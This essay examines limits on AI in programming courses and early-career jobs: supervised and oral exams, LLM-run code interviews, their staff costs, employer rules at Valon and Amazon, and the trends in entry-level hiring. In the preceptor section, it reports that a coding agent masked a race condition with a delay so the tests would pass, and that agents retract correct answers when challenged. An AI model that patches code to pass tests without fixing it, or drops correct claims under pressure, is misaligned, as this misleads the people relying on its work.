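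The ban itself is harder on some students than others. An instructor in Gu and colleagues' study described a student who is stuck at midnight with work due in the morning and nobody awake to help. A student with a job may be in that position every week, while a classmate whose parent writes software can get help at home. A student with dyslexia might want a model to point out a misspelt variable name, and a blind student might want it to describe the layout of a long file. A course can make exceptions, but students may have to disclose a disability to get one.

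Students who obey the rule also lose out when their classmates break it. One student in Tran and colleagues' survey was tired of getting the same grade as someone who had "spent 10 minutes on their homework with the help of AI". If a teacher announces a ban and never enforces it, only the honest students give up the help.

### Whether a rule can work without much enforcement

Supporters can reply that a rule may change behaviour even when most offenders are not caught. Provena offers some evidence for this. The instructors never used it to accuse anyone that term, yet 51% of students agreed that it deterred them from getting unauthorised help, and 67% that it made grading fairer. A few said that retyping a chatbot's answer was so tedious that they might as well learn the material. Others took the tool as a sign that the instructors cared about students doing their own work.

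Students were less likely to think that Provena deterred their classmates (only 37% did), and 60% believed that unauthorised help was at least somewhat frequent in the course. Fewer than half the class answered the survey, and those who did may have overstated their own honesty. The study also had no comparison group without Provena. Tran and colleagues conclude that students may need to see enforcement before they believe that anyone is stopping the cheating.

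Clear expectations probably help, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The one student Delphino managed to interview had used ChatGPT without disclosing it, mainly because the course had no policy. The student wanted teachers to explain the rule and the reasons for it in the syllabus. Azimi cites a 2026 Digital Education Council survey of students and staff, with more than 45,000 responses, in which 57% of students called the guidance on using AI in assessment inadequate. An instructor in the study by Gu and colleagues found that students admitted to using AI much more readily after hearing in lectures that the problem was a failure to learn, not AI. None of this evidence tests the effect of an honour code. That would require comparing similar classes with and without one.

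A ban meant to make students practice needs less enforcement than one meant to keep grades meaningful. If some students would have had a model write their loops, and a clear rule persuades half of them to write their own, that half gets the practice whatever the rest do. But a homework mark means little if a quarter of the class may have had a model do the work.

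## Testing under supervision instead of policing homework

A teacher who can't tell who wrote a homework program can stop trying to find out and grade students on what they do under observation. In *AI Has Not Made Computer Science Assessment Obsolete*, Rane (2026), who teaches computer science, describes asking a student why the algorithm in their working code was right and getting no answer. Rane now lets students use AI while they learn but expects them to explain, adapt and defend what they hand in. Homework then becomes practice for a supervised test, where the teacher can exclude AI or watch how students use it.

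### Paper exams and locked computers

The simplest version is a written exam in a room without devices. On paper, a student can trace the second-largest function for the list 4, 9, 7, explain why it skips the 7 and write the missing lines. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) describes an online workshop in July 2026 where about 70 computing teachers compared methods. The teachers found paper exams painful to mark. One now has students bring laptops and type their answers under supervision, so that software can do some of the marking.

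A university can also provide the computers and run them in kiosk mode, which blocks the browser and everything else except the exam software. Some universities have test centres where students choose when to take an exam. One teacher at the workshop runs four 50-minute exams this way. Exam scores fell by five points from one semester to the next, and the teacher suspects that students had done their assignments with AI. Homework marks alone would not have revealed the drop.

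### Quizzes on the student's own code

Chung (2026), in *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era*, describes a course at Lawrence Technological University in Michigan. Students could use AI on every assignment but took a closed-book written quiz on their work after the deadline. Most assignments counted for 2% of the course grade and the matching quiz questions for 5%. On a quiz, students might have to outline their algorithm, explain lines 40 to 50, fill in missing lines or write down what some code prints.

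Students who reported using more AI did not score clearly better or worse on the quizzes. Chung concludes that the quizzes reduced the risk of cognitive offloading, but the class had only 14 students, 13 of them graduates. With so few students, the correlation of 0.105 between AI use and total marks is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.60, so AI could have done considerable harm or good. There was also no comparison class without quizzes. Chung intends the model for students who have already passed two programming courses, but the motivation students reported might carry over to beginners. In this class, 93% said the quizzes motivated them to read and understand their code.

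### Weekly interviews about the code

*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* describes a similar approach in a beginners' course at Utah State University. The course forbade AI in 2023 and 2024. In autumn 2025, its 96 students could use AI as they liked, but after each weekly assignment they had a 15-minute interview, usually with one of 11 trained teaching assistants. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment's grade.

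The interviewers follow a script. With the code hidden, the student summarises the problem, describes the solution in plain English and says how much AI helped. The student then explains the code and runs it on test cases.

On the first of two supervised exams, these students scored about 2% higher on average than each of the two earlier classes. On the second, they scored 1.8% higher than the 2024 class and the same as the 2023 class. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the results make it unlikely that average scores fell by more than about 3%. The course's designers write that it "enhances student understanding", but the exam results do not show this.

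Students do seem to have used AI more, since the share of text they pasted or inserted in blocks rose from 61% to 68%. Yet they spent about as long on their assignments as the 2024 class, whereas the first-year students in Sydney finished much sooner when they had ChatGPT. Expecting an interview may have kept the Utah students working on their code.

The comparison can't show how AI affected the students' learning, because the course allowed AI, added the interviews and replaced lectures with videos and in-class exercises all at once. The last change freed one of the three weekly class days for interviews. AI might have lowered exam scores while the interviews raised them by the same amount, or none of the changes might have mattered. Courses that move lectures to video also tend to get slightly better results. Each year brought different students, and some in the earlier classes probably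 used AI despite the ban. The university could isolate the effect of AI by interviewing everyone and allowing AI in only half the sections, and the effect of the interviews by allowing AI everywhere and interviewing only half the students.

The exams also consisted of multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions, mostly about syntax, concepts and tracing. They did not test whether students could write a program, which is the skill supporters of a ban most want to protect. But the package did no worse on the skills the exams covered, so the results are still useful to a teacher choosing between the whole package and a ban that students often ignore.

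### Writing code in front of an examiner

*The Conversational Exam* (Barba and Stegner, 2026) describes a live coding exam for 58 engineering students in the second of two Python courses at George Washington University. Students sat at a table in groups of five or six with their laptops and shared their screens. Each student drew a question from a bag, read it aloud and had two minutes to write the code while explaining it. They then had three minutes for a second, harder question.

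One instructor asked the questions, another marked the answers and watched the screens, and a teaching assistant kept time. They had prepared a hint, an easier version and a harder follow-up for every question. Students could ask AI to explain an error message after their code failed, but not to write code for them.

The class averaged about 80%, and Barba and Stegner found it "quite clear" who had engaged with the course. They did not compare the scores with any other test, so this is only the instructors' impression. But the format shows whether a student can write code on the spot, which an interview about finished work may not.

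### What supervision costs

Suppose a first course has 300 students and each has a ten-minute interview:

300 × 10 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours

Those 50 hours of staff time cover one round, so ten rounds would take 500 hours. The estimate also leaves out scheduling, training and marking. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a course where 628 students each had two five-minute oral exams. The conversations alone would have taken about 105 hours, but the reported total was 180. With the same overhead, the 50 hours would become about 86.

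*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a much more time-consuming case, in which examining 40 students took 20 hours of a final-exam week.

| Format | Students | Staff time | Staff minutes per student, each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute interviews, without overhead | 300 | 50 hours a round | 10 |
| Two five-minute oral exams | 628 | 180 hours for both | 9 |
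| Utah State's interviews, without overhead | 96 | 24 hours a week | 15 |
| Conversational exam, without preparation | 58 | 15 hours | 16 |
| Oral final exam | 40 | 20 hours | 30 |

The group exam took only two days, but it didn't save labour. Three staff members sat through ten half-hour sessions, 15 staff hours in total, while one examiner could have examined each of the 58 students for ten minutes in under ten hours. Utah State's interviews took each assistant a little over two hours a week. The course has since grown to more than 200 students with the same 11 assistants, which roughly doubles the time each spends on interviews.

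*Experiences with Remote Examination Formats in Light of GPT-4* (2023) estimates that oral exams take less staff time than open-book written exams for classes below about 30 students, and more from about 40. Oral exams also need quiet rooms. In HERDSA's *Interactive orals at scale*, teachers describe booking rooms for three weeks to hold ten-minute conversations with 230 students about lesson plans.

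Purdue would have needed at least 267 hours to pursue every suspected student. That is enough time for nearly three rounds of ten-minute interviews with the whole class of 584.

### Interviews run by a language model

Sarne and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, interview students about their code in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The 247 students could use AI for their assignments. Afterwards, each sat alone in a room with a locked-down computer and two cameras, and had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about specific lines they had submitted. The model asked a harder question after a good answer and an easier one after a poor answer. Other copies of the model graded the interview and the code separately.

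The model cost at most $1.37 per interview on average. A person would have needed about 146 hours to conduct all 546 interviews. Staff instead spent about 40 hours running the system and 12 to 15 hours checking question topics and recordings, which comes to about six minutes per interview. Building the system took another 80 hours.

Interview scores rose with students' grades in their other courses (a correlation of 0.42) but were unrelated to the quality of the code they had submitted. This is what we would expect if AI had helped with the code and the interview measured the students' own ability. But Sarne and colleagues did not have human examiners score the same interviews, so nobody knows how often they would agree with the system. In one assignment, the system wrongly took points off 148 of 216 students for a fault in a file that staff had supplied. Only five students appealed their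 interview scores, but all five won.

Challen and Zilles report an even lower cost, about 25 cents per typed exam, from a trial with 11 students in a course on AI for people outside computer science. Neither trial tested beginning programmers. An introductory programming course has since used the Bar-Ilan system, but Sarne and colleagues give no results from that course.

### What a supervised test can miss

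At a computer, students can run their code, read the error message and try again, which they can't do on paper. In a paper exam they may lose marks for a forgotten colon that any editor would have flagged. A locked computer with an editor and Python installed removes most of this difference. Barba and Stegner object to locked computers too, because professionals work with documentation, the internet and AI, so a test without them is a poor measure of readiness for work. This objection matters less in a first course, where the teacher mainly needs to know whether a student can write a loop without help.

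Explaining code is also different from writing it. Teachers at the July workshop had seen students do well in oral exams by carefully studying AI-written code that they could not have produced. At Bar-Ilan, a student whose code looked machine-written scored 92 after explaining it step by step. That score is fair in a course that allows AI, but it doesn't show that the student could have written the code.

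Interviewers can test that skill more directly by asking students to change their code on the spot. If a student has handed in `return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]`, the interviewer could ask for a version that returns 9 for the list 9, 9, 4. Removing `set` is enough, and someone who understands the line can do it in seconds.

A final exam can also come too late to help. The workshop report describes a 700-student systems programming course with a large open-ended project, where failure rates on in-person tests rose. The instructor thought the students had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning when they weren't", rather than cheated.

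The usual answer is to test often, with little at stake each time. A student who fails a five-minute quiz in the second week still has most of the term to learn loops. Quizzes also make students practice recall, which helped students remember material in Roediger and Karpicke's study. At Utah State, about half of the survey respondents said they spent more time preparing for interviews as the semester went on. But none of the three courses compared frequent tests with a single final exam, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

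Nerves can lower scores as well. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes oral exams that an AI voice gave to two classes in a New York University course on managing AI products. In the first class, 83% of those surveyed found the exam more stressful than a written one. The AI often asked several questions at once, in a clone of a professor's voice that students found aggressive. The developers then changed the voice and made the AI group questions less often, and the figure in the next class was 63%.

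Students seem to find oral exams less stressful with practice, which is another reason to hold several. Challen and Zilles cite large courses with human examiners in which students' stress fell after their first oral exam. But repetition doesn't remove every difficulty. One New York student knew the material but struggled to express it in English under pressure. Typed answers may suit such students better, and Bar-Ilan also let students choose between Hebrew and English.

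Group exams make it hard to give a student extra time without the others noticing. Barba and Stegner tried to do it discreetly, but one student complained, preferring to see the extra time on a clock.

Examiners also vary. At Utah State, 31 of the 92 students who described what they disliked said that some interviewers were harsher or asked harder questions than others. In the course with 628 students, scores on the two oral exams correlated at only 0.34. The correlation at Bar-Ilan was similar, at 0.31, although each student's two interviews there covered different assignments. A single short interview is therefore a weak basis for an important decision, and an average of several is safer.

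### Using the test to end a ban

A supervised test could also determine when a limit on AI ends. Beginners would write their own code until they could trace a loop, fix a bug and write a short function on a locked-down computer. Those who passed could use AI in later work, and the others would practise and try again.

*The Effortless Trap* (2026) proposes a similar order. Students make a first attempt alone, get limited help from AI, and then take a test without it. They may use AI freely "once unaided competence is shown". The rule applies to each skill separately, so a student might generate loops with AI while still writing functions by hand. This follows each student's progress closely but would be hard to administer in a class of 300.

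Courses that lift limits on AI for each student who passes a test are hard to find. More often, students must pass an earlier course first, so one who masters the fundamentals in the fourth week still waits as long as everyone else. *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) describes a course at the University of Tartu in Estonia that students take after completing an introductory Python course. It encourages them to ask AI to explain code and help locate mistakes, but bans AI from programming tests and the final exam. The teacher in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* likewise keeps exams on paper once students may use AI on their data-structures projects.

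Testing for mastery is much older than language models. *Securing Bring-Your-Own-Device (BYOD) Programming Exams* (2020) cites a 1985 paper on a "mastery examination" in introductory computer science at Carnegie Mellon University.

Retakes would make such a test fairer but also easier to pass by luck. Suppose a student who isn't ready has a 30% chance of passing on any attempt, and each attempt uses new questions. The chance of passing at least once in three attempts is:

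1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

Requiring two passes in a row would cut a less prepared student's chance of getting through in the first two attempts to 9%. But a well-prepared student with a 90% chance of passing each time would have only an 81% chance of doing so. A short typed test that software can mark makes the extra attempts practical, whereas another round of interviews for 300 students would take 50 more hours.

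The test would not stop anyone from using AI at home before taking it. But a student who had pasted every exercise into a chatbot would probably fail and have to practise before using AI openly. Students who arrive with experience could pass the test in the first week and skip the ban, which is meant for beginners.

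## Limits on AI in first programming jobs

An employer pays beginners a salary while they learn and wants working software in return, whereas a university can wait while they practise for a test. A limit on AI at work therefore has to earn back what it costs, and the company that pays for it may not be the one that benefits.

### Who pays for the practice

Suppose a company hires a programmer straight from university and has to decide whether to allow AI-written code in the first year. These invented figures show the value of the programmer's work in thousands of dollars.

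| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI from the first day | 60 | 80 | 80 | 220 |
| No AI-written code in year 1 | 40 | 95 | 95 | 230 |

The limit costs the company $20,000 in the first year. The programmer then knows more and produces $15,000 more in each of the next two years, so the company ends up $10,000 ahead. But if there is an even chance that the programmer leaves after the first year, the expected return is:

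−20,000 + 0.5 × 30,000 = −5,000

A programmer who leaves takes the skill along, and the next employer benefits without having paid for it. To break even, the first company needs at least a two-in-three chance of keeping the programmer.

Keeping a skilled programmer also costs money, since other companies will offer more. If the company has to add $6,000 a year to the salary, it keeps only $18,000 of the $30,000 gain. That is less than it spent on the limit, so it loses money even if the programmer is certain to stay. The company and the programmer could share the cost through lower pay in the first year, but many graduates can't afford that.

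New programmers also have a reason to break the rule. Suppose two of them are reviewed after six months. One writes everything by hand and finishes eight tasks a month, while the other secretly uses a coding agent and finishes twelve. A manager who sees only the list of finished tasks will prefer the second. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers learned less about a new library when they used AI, but a six-month review is unlikely to test that knowledge.

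Nobody knows how much a limit reduces a programmer's output or how much it adds to their skill, the two numbers that matter most in this example. The loss of output probably grows as the tools improve. If the limit cost $35,000 in the first year, a later gain of $30,000 would not cover it, even if the programmer stayed.

### Fewer first jobs

The same calculation can discourage a company from hiring beginners at all. SignalFire is a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers in a large database. Its *State of Talent Report* (2026) compares recent hiring with hiring in 2019. The report's "Tech Majors" are 12 large companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

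| Change in hiring since 2019 | Tech Majors | Early-stage start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | −25% | −4% |
| Engineers | −11% | +7% |
| Entry-level jobs | about −65% | about −76% |

Companies still hire engineers at close to the old rate, but they seem to want people someone else has trained. SignalFire gives no separate entry-level figure for engineers, so the fall for beginning programmers could be smaller or larger than the table suggests. SignalFire attributes part of the fall to AI, which now does much of the routine debugging and testing that graduates used to do in their first 12 to 18 months. It also notes that there are unusually many experienced candidates for the number of openings.

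Large companies in South Korea used to recruit new software engineers in yearly cohorts, but *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that this system has largely collapsed. IT job postings fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% were for entry-level positions. According to the study, it is hard to show that AI caused the decline.

The best-known American estimate comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).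 Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the 19% figure measures the size of the gap, not how much of it AI caused. The figure covers many occupations, including customer service, though SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, names software developers among the groups with a notable decline. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

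Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, blame interest rates instead. Their paper, *Looking for the Ladder*, shows that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than half a year before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023, and they find it implausible that companies had reorganised around a chatbot within six months.

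They also argue that a general hiring freeze would look like a loss of young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or leaves for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them. Consistent with this, postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. SignalFire's figures suggest otherwise, perhaps because they count hires rather than postings, and a company can advertise a junior job but hire someone with experience.

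Google sells AI tools and has an interest in avoiding blame for graduate unemployment. The argument about timing is still strong for 2022 and 2023, but it explains the later years less well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they control for exposure to rate increases. The Google economists' data end in August 2025, before most of the recent growth in AI-written code.

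Studies of individual firms and of other countries also disagree. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's finding that firms adopting AI employed fewer juniors relative to seniors, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline among young workers in Denmark but concluded that AI was not driving it. A reasonable guess is that higher interest rates started the fall in the United States and AI has since prolonged it, but no study has established how much of the fall AI caused.

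Whatever the cause, when few companies hire beginners, applicants can't be choosy about jobs, and those who get one have more reason to appear to work quickly.

### Valon's rule exempts programmers

Valon, a New York company with 320 employees that makes mortgage management software, took AI tools away from most of its new hires in 2026. Smith (2026), in *Valon's AI onboarding rule*, reports that the rule covers finance, human resources and operations, including senior recruits. It doesn't apply to engineers. There is no fixed date for getting access; new hires get it when their manager judges that they understand the work well enough to notice when AI gets it wrong.

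Andrew Wang, Valon's chief executive, explained the restriction by saying that new staff used expensive models for simple tasks and that experienced colleagues had to correct the results. Valon was reportedly spending $15 million to $20 million a year on AI and expects the restriction to cut that to $4 million to $5 million. Learning was also a concern, since Wang asked readers for better ideas on "how to make sure people learn". But it's hard to know whether Valon would have adopted the rule just to help people learn, given how much money was involved.

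Valon exempts engineers because their colleagues review all code before it goes into the product, but that review protects the product, not the new programmer's learning. For other departments, Valon argues that people can't supervise work they don't understand, which applies just as well to a graduate directing a coding agent. Supporters of writing code by hand make the same argument about reviewing AI's work.

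The rule is still a useful model because it ends when a new hire shows competence, rather than after a set number of weeks. Its weakness is that it relies on a manager to judge that competence. Smith cites a figure of 58% for new managers who get no training for the role, and assessing competence is harder than most of what they do. A manager with a deadline also has a reason to declare a new hire competent early.

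### What Amazon did and did not require

In March 2026, several news organisations reported that Amazon had restricted how its less experienced engineers use AI, after a series of outages on its shopping site, one of which reportedly cost 6.3 million orders. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) described the plan similarly. The Decoder also reported that the Financial Times had obtained an internal email by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, and a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with AI.

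Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

Other reports fall between these accounts. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that engineers working on the affected systems had to get extra approvals and document their changes.

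Amazon may have tightened approval for certain systems, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. That would fit both its denial and the reports of extra approvals, but not the reported rule for juniors. Since Amazon denies that rule outright, the reports of it are poor evidence that large employers are limiting beginners' use of AI.

Even the version Amazon denies would have let junior engineers keep generating code, so it was not a ban. Its purpose was to keep the shopping site running. Junior engineers learn from a review only if the senior engineer explains why a change is dangerous instead of just clicking "approve" or "reject". The rule would also have given senior engineers more code to review, when review is already a bottleneck at many companies.

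### Supervising juniors who use AI

In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft propose keeping AI in first programming jobs and redesigning the jobs around it. They say coding agents help experienced engineers but slow down beginners, who lack the judgment to direct them. Companies therefore have an incentive to "hire seniors, automate juniors", and if they all do this, the profession will run out of senior engineers.

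One of their examples of this judgment involves a program that kept crashing because of a race condition. The agent inserted a short delay, which can hide such a bug from tests but doesn't remove it. A beginner who sees the tests pass may accept the change. Only someone who understands how the parts of the program wait for one another will object, and when an engineer did, the agent admitted its reasoning was wrong. Agents can also retract correct answers when challenged, so asking the agent whether it is sure doesn't help a beginner much.

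They propose a preceptor programme, in which an experienced engineer would guide three to five beginners within a product team for at least a year. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that the idea came from Hanselman's wife, who had a hospital preceptor when she was a student nurse. The beginners would join in prompting, debugging and reviewing, and their employer would expect them to learn more than they produce. Coding assistants would get a mode for beginners that asks questions before generating code, explains its choices and quizzes the learner. Preceptors could read the chat logs to see what a beginner hasn't understood.

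This is close to a hint-only tutor with a human teacher added. In course trials, such tutors have not clearly improved unaided exam results, and Russinovich and Hanselman present no trial of their own. A human mentor could make the approach more effective, particularly by noticing when a beginner accepts code without understanding it. Hanselman wants preceptor and beginner to be on an equal footing so that beginners ask questions freely, but the chat logs may discourage this. If a senior colleague reads every message, some beginners will take their most basic questions to a private chatbot.

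The programme would also be expensive. Russinovich and Hanselman put the usual ratio at around ten beginners to one technical lead. A company with 60 beginners would then need six leads, but under their plan it would need 12 to 20 preceptors. Those engineers' time is more valuable than it used to be. At Microsoft, seven engineers working part-time with AI built a preview of a new product in ten weeks. Every afternoon a preceptor spends with a beginner delays a lot of other work, and the beginner may still leave after the programme. Microsoft may be able to afford this, but a start-up with eight engineers probably can't.

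The University of Manchester already uses a simpler practice. Adrian Harwood, who heads research software engineering there, takes on undergraduates for year-long work placements. *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Harwood calls it futile to try to stop juniors from using AI. Instead, no junior ever does a project alone. Senior engineers review the juniors' code, including what AI wrote, and point out problems that a junior may lack the experience to see. Part of the job is teaching juniors "how to police the tool".

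A placement student will often work somewhere else after a year, so a company that followed the incentives in the earlier example would not bother. A university can justify the expense more easily because teaching is part of its purpose. Harwood gives no measurements of what the students learn, and juniors who can defend AI-written code in a review may still be unable to write it. But the practice needs no enforcement or new software, and a small team can start it the next day.

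### What a new programmer loses under a limit

The case against limits is stronger at work than in a first course. Someone with a programming job should already know the fundamentals, and anyone who does is no longer a beginner. Many companies also expect new staff to use AI. Fortune (2025) reports that technology chiefs credit coding assistants with helping new employees learn company-specific programming languages and get started sooner. It also reports that many of them closely monitor how much their staff use the tools. A programmer who follows a mentor's advice to code without AI could look, in that usage data, like someone who refuses to adapt.

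In some companies the stakes may be higher. *Proton CEO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 404 Media report that the encrypted email provider Proton would interview its staff again in November about their use of AI, and that the results might determine who kept their job. Proton denies that it plans layoffs. Whatever came of the interviews, a junior programmer who reads such news is unlikely to volunteer to go without AI for a year.

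There is also evidence that inexperienced workers gain most from AI. Smith cites a study of contact-centre staff by Li, Raymond and Brynjolfsson, in which an AI assistant raised output by 14% on average, by 35% among the least experienced and hardly at all among the most experienced. Li argues that the assistant helped new staff improve faster. This is a serious point against keeping AI from new hires, but programming is different because a programmer can hand an agent the whole task, while contact-centre staff still hold the conversation themselves.

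Employers have their own reasons to limit AI use, mostly cost. *CIOs and CTOs spent years lauding AI* (Kell, 2026) reports that technology leaders have begun to cap usage and teach staff that smaller, cheaper models can often do the job. *Our most prolific engineers* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Amazon told its engineers in October 2026 that not every task needs AI. These caps also apply to experienced staff and have nothing to do with learning, but they make it easier for a junior programmer to write a small function by hand without seeming backward.

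An employer that cares about unaided skill can test it before hiring. The head of BYU-Idaho's computer science department expects interviewers to do so on paper, but it is unclear how common such interviews are. An interview without AI takes an hour or two and costs a company far less than a year of slower work. It also gives students a reason to practise without AI before they apply. But a company that holds such interviews is selecting people who have already learned to program unaided, and it leaves the cost of teaching them to a university, a previous employer or the programmers themselves.
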